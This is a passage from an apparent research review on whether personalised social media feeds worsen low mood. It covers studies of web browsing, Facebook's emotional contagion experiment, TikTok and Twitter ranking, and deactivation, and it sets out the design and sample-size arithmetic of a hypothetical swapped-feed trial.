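Some of the most detailed evidence comes from web pages rather than feeds. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) ran four studies with 1,145 people in total. In the first two, people browsed the web for either 20 minutes a day over five days or 30 minutes on one day, then shared their browsing history. Kelly and Sharot downloaded the text of the pages and used a standard word list to calculate the share of strongly negative words, such as "despise" and "danger".

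In both studies, people who started in a worse mood visited more negative pages. People who visited more negative pages also reported a worse mood afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for their starting mood. People with more symptoms of mental illness visited more negative pages too, but the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.14, so each measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Positive pages had no consistent relationship with mood or symptoms.

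These results don't establish causation. A worrying email halfway through a session could both darken someone's mood and send her to a page about redundancy law. So in the third study, Kelly and Sharot chose the pages themselves. They had 55 people read two very negative pages and 47 people read two neutral ones. Those who read the negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain (p < 0.001). (The paper prints the two groups' average moods with signs that contradict this, but its regression and its text agree on the direction.)

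Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. In the group that had read negative pages, 3.4% of the words on the pages people chose were strongly negative, compared with 2.6% in the other group. The standardised difference (d), which is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread within them, was about 0.44. With one person picked at random from each group, the one who had read negative pages would have chosen the more negative pages roughly 62% of the time.

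This is good evidence that negative content can lower mood for a few minutes, but the study had weaknesses. Kelly and Sharot did not assign people at random. They ran the two conditions within 35 minutes of each other under identical advertisements, so people didn't know which condition they were joining. This is close to random assignment, but people who answer an advertisement at once may differ from those who answer half an hour later. Kelly and Sharot also excluded 37 of the 139 participants because their free browsing produced too little text. If the negative pages made some people give up or switch to videos, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

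The effect of mood on the content people choose is less certain than the effect of content on mood. The experiment changed people's moods and the subjects on their minds at the same time, so topic may explain some of the apparent effect of mood, as it may with feeds. For example, someone who has just read about a murder trial may look up the verdict out of curiosity, not because she feels worse.

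### A loop without a feed

Kelly and Sharot conclude that mood and browsing form a loop in which low mood leads people to negative content, which lowers their mood further. The researchers, rather than a personalised feed, chose the pages that started this loop. Search engines and news sites may have ranked some of what people found later, but the two groups differed only in the two pages they were given. The loop can therefore arise from people's own choices.

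To blame a feed for lowering users' moods, researchers have to show that it strengthens the loop between low mood and sad content. Suppose they found that users of a video app watch more sad videos when they feel low, and feel worse afterwards. People also had such loops with records and library books, so this finding alone wouldn't show that the feed made the loop stronger.

For example, suppose the user would watch 12 sad videos on Saturday if she picked every video herself, and each lowers her mood that evening by half a point. The loop then lowers her mood by 6 points. If the feed leads her to watch 20, her mood falls by 10 points, 4 of them because of the feed. If the feed leads her to watch only 8, the loop still exists, but the feed has weakened it. Kelly and Sharot think recommendation algorithms may make the loop worse. They also mention that algorithms may steer people away from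 what they would have looked for, which would make the loop harder to detect.

The fourth study tested whether people would choose differently if they knew how pages tend to make readers feel. Kelly and Sharot showed 109 people real Google results for common searches. Each search had one cheerful, one grim and one neutral result. About half the people also saw a label beside each result, on a scale from "feel better" to "feel worse". Those who saw labels picked fewer grim pages, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). They did not clearly pick more cheerful ones.

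In a follow-up, another 200 people all saw labels. They picked cheerful pages 48% of the time and grim ones 24%, and they reported better moods after the more cheerful pages. But there was no unlabelled group for comparison, so the follow-up can't show that labels improved anyone's mood. Someone who already felt better after the third page may have picked a cheerful fourth one. Being told that a page will make them feel better may also lift people's mood by itself, or at least their ratings.

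Still, the labels suggest that people who pick gloomy pages don't always want gloomy content. They have less chance to avoid it in a short-video feed, because each video starts before they know what it is about. Kelly and Sharot don't recommend labelling content by mood alone, since a grim page about smoking and cancer may save a reader's life.

### The Facebook experiment

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered what 689,003 people saw in their Facebook News Feed for one week in January 2012. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts, an effect called emotional contagion.

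The software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It hid positive posts from some users and negative posts from others. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of that kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages. Control groups had a similar number of posts left out at random, so that any difference would come from the emotional content and not from a shorter feed.

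Kramer and colleagues then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. The table shows how the percentages of positive and negative words changed compared with the control groups.

| Change to the feed | Positive words in users' posts | Negative words in users' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

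All four changes fit emotional contagion, but they are tiny. A fall of 0.10 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand, or one per 25 posts at the average length of about 40 words. The largest effect size (d) was 0.02. A randomly chosen user who was shown fewer positive posts would have used a smaller share of positive words than a randomly chosen control user about 50.6% of the time. Showing users fewer positive posts also reduced their activity in this case, as they wrote about 3% fewer words.

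Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, estimating that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a reasonable point about public health, but it doesn't show that the feed made any one person noticeably sadder. The small average doesn't rule that out either, because it would still be 0.02 if one user in 50 had shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all.

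### Whether the words reflected feelings

A more serious objection is that nobody asked the users how they felt. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks …* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) compared young adults' moods with their Facebook posts in four experience-sampling studies. The number of emotional words in the posts and how people felt did not predict each other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict people's feelings, so the posts contained information about mood that counting words missed.

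*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) also reports weak correlations, of 0.1 to 0.2, between emotional words and emotional states for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. The British Psychological Society describes research that compared 1,579 samples of recorded everyday speech with the speakers' reported moods and found no association.

A poor measure of mood can understate an effect as well as exaggerate it. Suppose hiding posts in the Facebook experiment changed people's words only by changing their mood, and words and mood correlate at 0.2. Then a d of 0.02 for words implies a d of about 0.1 for mood. But if people just copied the tone of what they read, their moods may not have changed at all.

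Kramer and colleagues reply that copying can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. Galen Panger, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, notes that hiding one kind of post raises the other kind's share of the feed, so these people also saw a higher proportion of positive posts, which they might have copied. For example, positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. If no post contained both, hiding half of the positive posts would raise the share of negative posts from 22.4% to 29.2%. Some posts did contain both, which complicates the calculation, and Kramer did not know how many. Panger suggests that researchers could instead use phone notifications to ask people about their mood during the day.

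The public argument was mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its programme for protecting research participants did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the paper, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but he was concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

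Some researchers have studied contagion without altering anyone's feed. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cite the ethical problem as a reason for only observing what a sample of Twitter users saw and posted over a week. This avoids the problem but makes it hard again to separate cause from coincidence. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used the weather. Rain in one city changed the emotional wording of posts there and of posts by friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. Because rain in one city has little to do with events in the lives of people in another, it works somewhat like random assignment. But this method still judges emotion by the words people post, so it has the same weakness as the Facebook experiment.

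### Short videos, minute by minute

Experiments with short videos avoid that weakness by asking people how they feel. Jones, Pasternak and Heerey (2026), in *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood*, analysed responses from 323 people, nearly all young women, who had each watched 20 TikTok videos lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The videos came from five categories and appeared in random order. Three categories were about bodies: "thinspiration", which promotes thinness, "fitspiration", which promotes a thin and muscular look, and body positivity. The other two were cute animals and neutral clips of activities such as painting or pouring cement. After each video, participants used two sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how good and how bad it had made them feel.

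Thinspiration and fitspiration videos made people feel worse than neutral clips did, while videos of animals and body positivity made them feel better. Each person watched every category, so stable differences between people can't explain these results. But participants were asked how each video made them feel, which invites them to report an effect, and they gave their ratings within seconds of watching. The ratings are therefore evidence of brief reactions, not of moods that last for days.

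The same video also affected some people more than others. Before watching, participants completed a questionnaire about how much they judged themselves by their appearance, scored from 1 to 5. For each extra point, thinspiration's effect on bad feeling was about 7.5 points larger on the slider. If a feed learns to show such videos to people who linger on them, and the videos upset those same people most, an experiment that shows everyone the same videos will understate the harm.

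In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (2025), Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave tested videos over a longer period, with students at an American university. Landgrave explains in CU Boulder's *TikTok doesn't change minds, it changes moods* (2026) that they randomly assigned each student to watch Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or non-political videos for a week. All the videos had recently been popular on TikTok. The political videos increased negative feelings but seemed not to change political attitudes. However, the non-political videos were mostly of animals, and animal videos lifted people's moods in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, so some of the difference in mood may come from animals cheering up the control group.

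Most other experiments in this area concern body image. Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies of TikTok, eating disorders and body image, along with other research, in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*. They found that the samples were mostly young women and did not represent the wider population. In a typical experiment, described in the 2025 review *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, 120 young women watched either fitspiration or art videos, and those who watched fitspiration reported a more negative mood. Videos about divorce may affect mood differently, because they give a viewer less reason to compare her body with anyone's.

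Testing a larger range of videos would make the results depend less on a handful of clips. The AEA RCT Registry's *Emotions and Social Media Content* describes an experiment, due to run until the end of 2026, in which people watch a random feed of one-third political videos, one-third videos likely to cause envy, and one-third other videos. The researchers plan to use enough videos that only 5 to 10 people see each one.

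Differences between people also appear in daily life. In earlier work with the same 200 children, Irmer and Schmiedek found no average link between how much a child used social media on a given day and how bad the child felt, but the strength of the link varied substantially from child to child. Some children may therefore feel worse on days of heavy use even though the average link is near zero. The diaries recorded how much the children used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not what they saw there. The researchers also did not assign anyone's use, so a link could arise because a child who has a bad day at school spends longer on TikTok.

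### Why sad people watch sad videos

How a feed affects a low mood also depends on what people choose when they feel low. The media psychologist Dolf Zillmann argued in his theory of mood management that people choose media, often without realising it, to end bad moods and prolong good ones. Choosing something cheerful to end a bad mood is called mood repair. If the user does this, she will skip the monologue and watch the comedy sketch, and a feed that adapts to her choices will become lighter.

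The opposite pattern is mood-congruent choice, in which people choose content that matches how they feel. Kelly and Sharot's participants did this on average. Allison Eden, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says in The Public's Radio's *Got 3 minutes?* that people in her research tended to seek out scary or sad content when in bad moods, and more so as their moods worsened. But in the research on college students that Russell describes, lonely students tended to choose content that matched their mood, while depressed or anxious ones tended towards mood repair.

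The kind of negativity may also matter. Hasan and colleagues compared posts that expressed hopeless thoughts, such as "I'll never find love", with posts that were about as negative but not distorted, such as a complaint about a slow new phone. People with more symptoms of depression were drawn to the hopeless posts, but they liked the other negative posts about as often as other people did. After a short lesson in recognising distorted thoughts, people engaged less with the hopeless posts, in some cases by up to half. As with the labels on search results, this suggests that the attraction depends partly on people not noticing what kind of content they are looking at.

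People can also choose sad content because it comforts them. In interviews for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026), a 19-year-old woman described pausing on Instagram videos that reflected how she felt, "and then it just spirals". Other participants said that comforting content strengthened their sense of belonging. Such interviews can show that both experiences occur, but not how common they are or whether the comfort lasts.

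Using an app might also weaken whatever mood a person brings to it. In *Social media's influence on momentary emotion based on people's initial mood*, Tuck, Long and Thompson (2023) ran an experiment to test whether social media makes happy people happier and sad people sadder. They expected that it would, but they titled their later account *Social media dampens emotions*. Dampening would be a relief for someone who starts out sad. But moods that researchers induce usually fade within minutes, so the effect of social media should be measured against how people feel after spending the same amount of time on something else.

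For the user with the bad week, these possibilities lead to different weekends:

| Why she chooses videos | Friday night | Her feed by Sunday | Effect on her mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| They match her mood, and keep her low | Replays the monologue | Mostly sad | Slower recovery |
| They cheer her up | Skips to the comedy sketch | Mostly light | Faster recovery |
| They console her | Replays the monologue | Mostly sad | Faster recovery, perhaps after some tears |

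In the first and last rows, she does the same thing and gets the same feed, but the videos have opposite effects on her. A rating straight after the monologue might not separate the two cases either, because she may cry in both and the difference might only appear the next day.

In a better experiment, researchers would ask people who have had a bad week whether they would rather watch the monologue or the comedy, then toss a coin to decide which one each person gets. Suppose half of them prefer the monologue, and their average mood the next evening is −8 if they watched it and −11 if they watched the comedy. The other half prefer the comedy, and they average −12 after the monologue and −9 after the comedy. The overall average is −10 after either video, so researchers who ignored preferences would find no effect. Yet a feed that follows behaviour would show the monologue mainly to people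 who prefer it, and in this example it helps them. If those people instead averaged −11 after the monologue and −8 after the comedy, the feed would be showing the monologue mainly to people it harms.

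## Testing whether personalisation makes low mood worse than another feed would

An experiment that randomly shows people either the divorce monologue or the comedy sketch can measure what each video does to the people who would have picked it. That isn't enough to determine whether a personalised feed is bad for someone in a low mood, which also depends on what they would see instead.

### Worse than what?

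An algorithm's effect on mood is the difference between users' mood with its feed and their mood with another feed. People often speak of "the effect of the algorithm" without naming the other feed, which leaves the effect undefined.

Suppose the user's personalised feed leaves her at −8 on Sunday, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The moods below are invented.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Her mood on Sunday | Effect of her own feed |
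|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological: the newest posts from accounts she follows | Does ranking matter, given whom she follows? | −9 | +1 |
| Popular: what most people are watching | Does fitting the feed to her matter? | −6 | −2 |
| Random: any video in stock, with equal chances | Does selection of any kind matter? | −7 | −1 |
| The feed of a similar person in an ordinary mood | Does it matter that the feed responds to her, and not to someone like her? | −5 | −3 |
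| The option without profiling that EU law requires | Would she gain by using her legal opt-out? | −9 or −6 | +1 or −2 |
| No platform | Would she be better off without the app? | −8 | 0 |

In this example she still follows her former partner, so the chronological feed shows her his photographs from a party. Without the app, she just lies awake. All the effects in the last column are correct, so the company could truthfully say that its ranking cheers her up, and a critic that it makes her sadder.

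None of these baselines is neutral. A popular feed still depends on engagement, but that of all users instead of hers alone. A random feed would consist mostly of videos that hardly anyone wants to watch, so it might mainly test what happens when she closes the app. On a service where most videos come from strangers, a chronological feed of followed accounts might run out in ten minutes.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, consider a chronological feed as such an option, but a platform could also offer a feed of popular posts, so the table gives two figures. Comparing people who switch to the option with people who don't would not measure its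 effect, since someone may switch because her feed has started to upset her.

### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used the chronological baseline. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy each one made them feel.

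Milli and colleagues found that the ranked tweets made readers feel more happiness, anger, anxiety and sadness. They had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. Anger rose the most, by 0.27 standard deviations, followed by anxiety and happiness at 0.12 each and sadness at 0.09. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37. So the ranking favoured emotional tweets in general, and angry ones far more than sad ones. A short-video app with less politics might have a different pattern.

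This comparison controls for who people follow, but it doesn't show whether they wanted the more emotional tweets. Milli and colleagues therefore took the same twenty or so tweets and built a third feed from the ten that each person most wanted to see more of. This feed made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did. But some of the improvement could come from the survey's design. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it in the same survey, and someone who has just reported that a tweet made her sad may be less likely to ask for more like it.

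The study measured brief reactions to single tweets. Because each person read tweets from both feeds mixed together, it can't show how they would have felt after an hour with only one feed. The ranking also influences the chronological baseline, as Milli and colleagues point out, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds and writers may learn to produce whatever the ranking promotes. If Twitter's ranking had already made the newest tweets angrier, comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's effect.

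### Reordering real feeds

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues altered the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days. A browser extension moved posts up or down if they expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. Seeing more of these posts immediately increased negative emotions, including anger and sadness. Because the baseline was X's ordinary ranking, the experiment tested the effect of changing the amount of one kind of content in a personalised feed, not the effect of personalisation itself.

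In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, lasting about six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep the default ranking or to receive one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from reputable sources.

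Stray and colleagues measured well-being with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often in the past two weeks someone has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The average effect across all five alternatives was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019, which indicates how far chance might move the estimate. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, which is good evidence against any sizeable average effect of these changes.

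Evidence about feelings in the moment is much weaker. The extension sometimes inserted a question into the feed asking whether reading it that day made the person feel angry, sad or disgusted. The estimated effect was again close to zero (−0.016), but its standard error was 0.282, so a substantial effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

Participants who saw the alternative rankings did report worse experiences on the platforms. They scored 0.038 standard deviations lower on an index of good and bad experiences, such as making meaningful connections or seeing something that affected them negatively. Most of this drop came from the two alternatives that added news or challenged stereotypes. A ranking can evidently make a platform a little less pleasant without detectably changing general well-being.

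This result may be weak evidence about the user with the bad week, because all five alternatives started from a personalised feed and mostly changed its political content. None was designed to reduce sad content. Two favoured posts that showed compassion or told a personal story, so they might have ranked a written version of the divorce monologue higher.

Participants also had little exposure to the altered feeds. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. It did not change the feeds on their phones or move videos that had no text. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of changing the feed of someone who watches short videos in bed for two hours.

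### Taking the platform away

Account deactivation experiments use the last baseline in the table. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to stay off the platform for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to people who kept using it. Allcott and a larger team ran a later experiment before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored about 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was about 0.04.

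These average benefits are small, and we can't tell from the results how much of them comes from losing the ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook also loses party invitations, family arguments and a reason to check her phone.

The effect of deactivating an app can be larger or smaller than the effect of its personalised ranking. Suppose a user's mood would be −6 without the app, and −8 with either a personalised or a chronological feed. Deactivation would improve her mood by 2 points, although the ranking has no effect. Now suppose her mood would be −8 without the app, −8 with a personalised feed and −5 with a chronological one. Deactivation would have no effect, even though the ranking lowers her mood by 3 points, because this cancels the 3-point benefit she would get from the app with a chronological feed.

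### What an average of zero can hide

As in the Facebook experiment, a small average effect could hide a larger effect on a minority, and most participants were probably not in a low mood. Suppose one participant in ten was, and the ranking affected only them. If an alternative feed improved their well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, the average over all participants would rise by 0.03. That is within Stray and colleagues' confidence interval, so their experiment could not have distinguished it from no effect.

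Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, as in the example of the monologue and the comedy. If a personalised feed lowers the mood of a fifth of users by 0.2 standard deviations and raises everyone else's by 0.05, the average effect is zero.

Stray and colleagues checked whether the effect on well-being differed by party, race or gender, and found no clear differences. They did not report results by how people felt at the start. Participants answered the WHO-5 before the experiment began, so somebody could still make that comparison with the existing data. It would be a weak test, because people's moods may have changed between signing up in August and taking the survey in January. A better test would compare people who are in a low mood while the feed is changing. Reinforcement is a claim about what happens during bad weeks, so a null result for users in general doesn't count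 strongly against it.

None of this is evidence that such an effect exists. An average effect of zero is equally compatible with harm to a minority and with no effect on anybody, so a critic who argues that the average hides a harmed subgroup has to find one.

### Language after people join a feed

Observational data can cover far more people than an experiment. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) analysed 235 million posts by 4 million users of Bluesky, a social network where people can choose among feeds run by independent developers and communities. They looked at what happened to users' language after their first engagement with one of three feeds: News, Science, or Blacksky, which centres on Black users.

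Pal and colleagues matched these users with similar people who never engaged with the feed. They used over 500 facts about users' earlier behaviour, such as how often they posted and what kinds of words they used, to estimate how likely each person was to engage, then compared people with similar estimated chances. Those who never engaged had no starting date, so the researchers gave them artificial ones with a spread similar to that of the first group's dates.

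After joining, users of all three feeds wrote more negative emotional words and fewer positive words than the comparison group. The difference in negative words was 0.20 standard deviations for News and Blacksky and 0.09 for Science. Much of the negative language from News and Blacksky users was angry. Users of all three feeds also wrote slightly more sad words, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

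This pattern resembles the one on Twitter, with more anger than sadness, but it is weaker evidence that a feed affected anyone's feelings. Someone may start following a news feed because an event has already upset her, and matching on her earlier posts can't correct for that. Pal and colleagues accept that their design does not establish causality. They also treated the groups as well matched if they differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations on each characteristic, and a few characteristics in the Blacksky comparison differed by more than that. Since the effects on emotional language were only 0.09 to 0.20, small pre-existing differences could account for a good part of them.

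Studies of Facebook users have shown that emotional words are a poor measure of mood. They are especially poor here, because a person who starts writing about wars and elections will use words like "attack" and "threat" even if she is cheerful. The study also compared people who had joined a themed feed with people who had not, so it doesn't show what a feed that adapts to each user would add.

### How far a platform could steer its users

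Reranking experiments measure the effects of particular changes. Performative power, as Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner define it, covers what a platform could do if it chose to. It is the largest average change that the platform could cause in its users by any action in a specified set. Applied to mood, with N users, it can be written as

P = max over actions f of (1/N) × Σ |mood of user u under f − mood of user u now|

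The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall both count as positive, so they can't cancel out. In the example where a fifth of users lose 0.2 standard deviations and the rest gain 0.05, the average effect is zero, but the average size of the change is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 standard deviations.

Nobody can observe that figure directly, because each person has only one feed at a time. A randomised experiment gives a minimum, since the average size of the change can't be smaller than the size of the difference between the group averages. Measuring the difference within each subgroup and averaging the sizes can raise this minimum. In the same example, separate results for the two subgroups would give the full 0.08.

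Performative power also depends on which of the platform's actions are counted and how long they last. A platform that can only reorder the posts a user would see anyway has less of it than one that can fill her feed with any post it has. High performative power would support a complaint about domination more directly than one about manipulation.

Mendler-Dünner, Hardt and Gabriele Carovano later measured this kind of power in web search. Volunteers installed a browser extension that quietly rearranged some of their search results at random. The researchers compared tens of thousands of clicks under different arrangements to estimate how much traffic a search engine can redirect just by changing the order. Results lost a substantial share of their clicks when the extension moved them down from the top.

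Something similar happens on social media. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts. Participants had two minutes to select one to three of the ten posts in a screenshot. The researchers rotated the order, so different people saw the same post in different places. Moving a post from the top to the bottom half of the list cut its odds of being selected by about 40%. For example, if a quarter of people would choose a post at the top, about a sixth would choose it lower down.

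Few participants gave position as a reason for their choices, and position made no clear difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. So the order steered their attention without changing their opinion of what they saw. Power over attention does not establish power over mood, because a platform that can get millions of people to watch one video instead of another can change their moods that way only if the two videos affect them differently.

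On a short-video app, where the next video starts by itself, ranking may steer attention even more strongly than it does on a list.

### A trial with swapped feeds

The existing experiments either change a small part of a personalised feed or remove the platform altogether. To test whether personalisation reinforces low mood, researchers would need to give some people in a low mood a feed that doesn't respond to their mood, and see whether they recover faster than those who keep their personalised feed.

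In such a trial, volunteers would first rate their mood several times a day for a week or two. When someone's ratings fell well below her usual level and stayed there for two days, she would enter the trial that evening as a low-mood participant. Other volunteers would enter on ordinary days. Within each group, a computer would randomly give each person one of three feeds:

- her own personalised feed, which continues to respond to what she does
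- the feed of a matched person, of the same age and country and with similar viewing habits a month earlier, who is in an ordinary mood
- a popular feed, which is the same for everyone in her country

The matched feed must not adapt to the participant. Feeds adapted quickly in the TikTok audit by Baumann and colleagues, so a matched feed that learned from what she watches might become her own feed before the weekend ended. The app would therefore replay what the matched person's feed contained that day, which requires that person's consent.

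The choice of match determines what the trial tests. If the user's match has not been through a break-up, the two feeds will differ in both topic and mood, so the comparison measures everything the app did in response to her bad week. If her match has also just broken up with someone but feels fine about it, both feeds will contain break-up videos, and the comparison comes closer to isolating the app's response to her mood. Such matches would be harder to find.

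Participants would continue to rate their mood at random times, whether or not they had opened the app. The first week matters most, because reinforcement may only delay recovery, in which case the difference between the feeds eventually disappears. In World B of the earlier example, the matching feed leaves the user's mood almost 4 points lower on Sunday than a neutral feed would, but less than half a point lower two weeks after the bad Friday. A survey at the end of a long trial would miss almost all of this difference.

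Suppose the average ratings for the first week, on a slider from 0 to 100, are as follows.

| Group | Own feed | Matched feed | Popular feed | Own minus matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 38 | 41 | 39 | −3 |
| Ordinary mood | 62 | 62 | 61 | 0 |

Reinforcement is the difference between the two groups' effects:

(38 − 41) − (62 − 62) = −3

People in a low mood did 3 points worse with their own feeds than with the matched ones, while other people did equally well with either. If both groups had done 3 points worse with their own feeds, those feeds would have been bad for both groups, but there would be no sign that they were especially bad for people who were already low.

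Researchers who looked only at the difference could wrongly conclude that personal feeds had made low mood worse. If the feeds had no effect on the low-mood group but raised everyone else's mood by 3 points, the formula would also give −3. Researchers should therefore claim reinforcement only if the effect in the low-mood group is itself negative.

Compared with the popular feed, personal feeds lower the first group's mood by 1 point and raise the second group's by 1 point. Switching gloomy users to popular videos would therefore help them, but the results for the matched feeds suggest a larger improvement is possible. Perhaps popular videos bore them. The app should also record viewing time, since people who dislike their new feed may use it less, and any improvement in their mood might come from sleeping more instead.

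### How many people the trial needs

The size of a trial depends mostly on the size of the effect it has to detect. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 3-point difference between two arms gives a standardised difference (d) of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm is about

n = 16 / d²

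The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

Reinforcement is harder to detect than a simple difference because it is an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. With the same total number of people, each group's effect is estimated from only half of them, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

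| Effect (d) | Per arm, simple comparison | Total, own and matched feeds | Total for an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 0.09, as for leaving Facebook in 2018 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 |

Adding the popular feed as a third arm increases the totals by half, so the trial would need 4,800 people to detect an interaction of 0.2 and 19,200 to detect one of 0.1.

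Adjusting for mood ratings taken before the trial can reduce the number of people needed, because much of the variation in mood is between people who are usually cheerful and people who aren't. If earlier ratings correlate at 0.7 with later ones, the adjustment roughly halves the number.

Recruitment, however, would be difficult. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 to obtain their sample, and only about 40% of that sample completed the final survey. With the same losses, a trial that needs 4,800 people to finish would have to enrol 12,000, half of them people having a bad week.

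An academic team could perhaps run a trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.2, but probably not one of 0.03. A large platform could easily find 140,000 participants if it were willing to ask them how they feel. An effect of 0.03 is less than half a point on the slider above. No individual would notice it, but across hundreds of millions of users it might still concern a health ministry.

### Distress, dropout and spillover

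The trial would recruit people who feel bad, and some of them may get worse. Participants who keep their own feeds would see what they would have seen anyway, but the researchers would now know about their distress and would have to respond to it. They should exclude people who are already in crisis and set rules in advance for everyone else. For example, if a participant's ratings stay below 20 for three days, or she reports thoughts of harming herself, a clinician would contact her that day and offer to withdraw her from the trial.

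The safety rules have to be identical in every arm, and the analysis has to include the people who stop. Suppose 400 low-mood participants keep their own feeds and have an average rating of 38. The clinicians withdraw 40 of them, whose average is 10. If the researchers leave these 40 out, the average for the rest is 41.1, about the same as in the matched arm, and the results no longer show the severe harm that led to the withdrawals. The researchers should keep collecting ratings from everyone who agrees, and analyse people in the arm they started in. Calls from clinicians may also improve people's moods, which would make any harm look smaller than it would be outside the trial.

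An independent committee should also examine the results during the trial and stop it if one feed is clearly doing damage. The committee needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, because checking the data five times at that level gives about a 14% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist.

Dropout can distort the results even when nobody has intervened. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people assigned to different rankings completed the surveys at different rates, but equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people leave. In the trial, some participants with their own feeds might stop answering because they feel too low, while the same number with matched feeds stop because the videos bore them. The people who remained with their own feeds would then be unusually cheerful. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis under pessimistic assumptions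 about the missing ratings and seeing whether the conclusion changes. A simpler safeguard is to reduce dropout. Stray and colleagues suspected that confusion about payment led many participants to uninstall the extension, and said they would send monthly updates if they ran the study again.

Spillover occurs when one participant's feed affects another participant. A woman who keeps her own feed may send the divorce monologue to a friend who has the matched feed, which makes the two arms more alike and the effect look smaller. The app may also retrain its model on views from the trial, so that the swapped feeds gradually influence everybody's recommendations. Researchers could keep the trial's records out of retraining and assign whole groups of friends to the same kind of feed. But friends tend to have similar moods, so each added friend provides less information than a stranger would. With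 groups of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' moods, the trial would need almost twice as many people as one that assigned feeds individually.

Some effects appear only when a platform changes the feed for everyone, and experiments on individual users aren't designed to detect them. Pisani and colleagues simulated such a change with a model they fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, switching all users to a chronological feed spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets and made the audiences of those accounts overlap more.

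The simulation doesn't cover mood, and it treats posts by politicians and news outlets as fixed. On a video app, the supply of sad videos depends partly on the feed. If the ranking stopped promoting them, fewer people might film themselves talking about their divorces, and even users who never joined the trial would see fewer such videos. To estimate this effect, a platform could change the ranking for a tenth of users in some cities and nine-tenths in others, then compare moods between the two groups of cities among users whose own ranking hadn't changed.

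## Testing whether the system chooses content for its effect on mood

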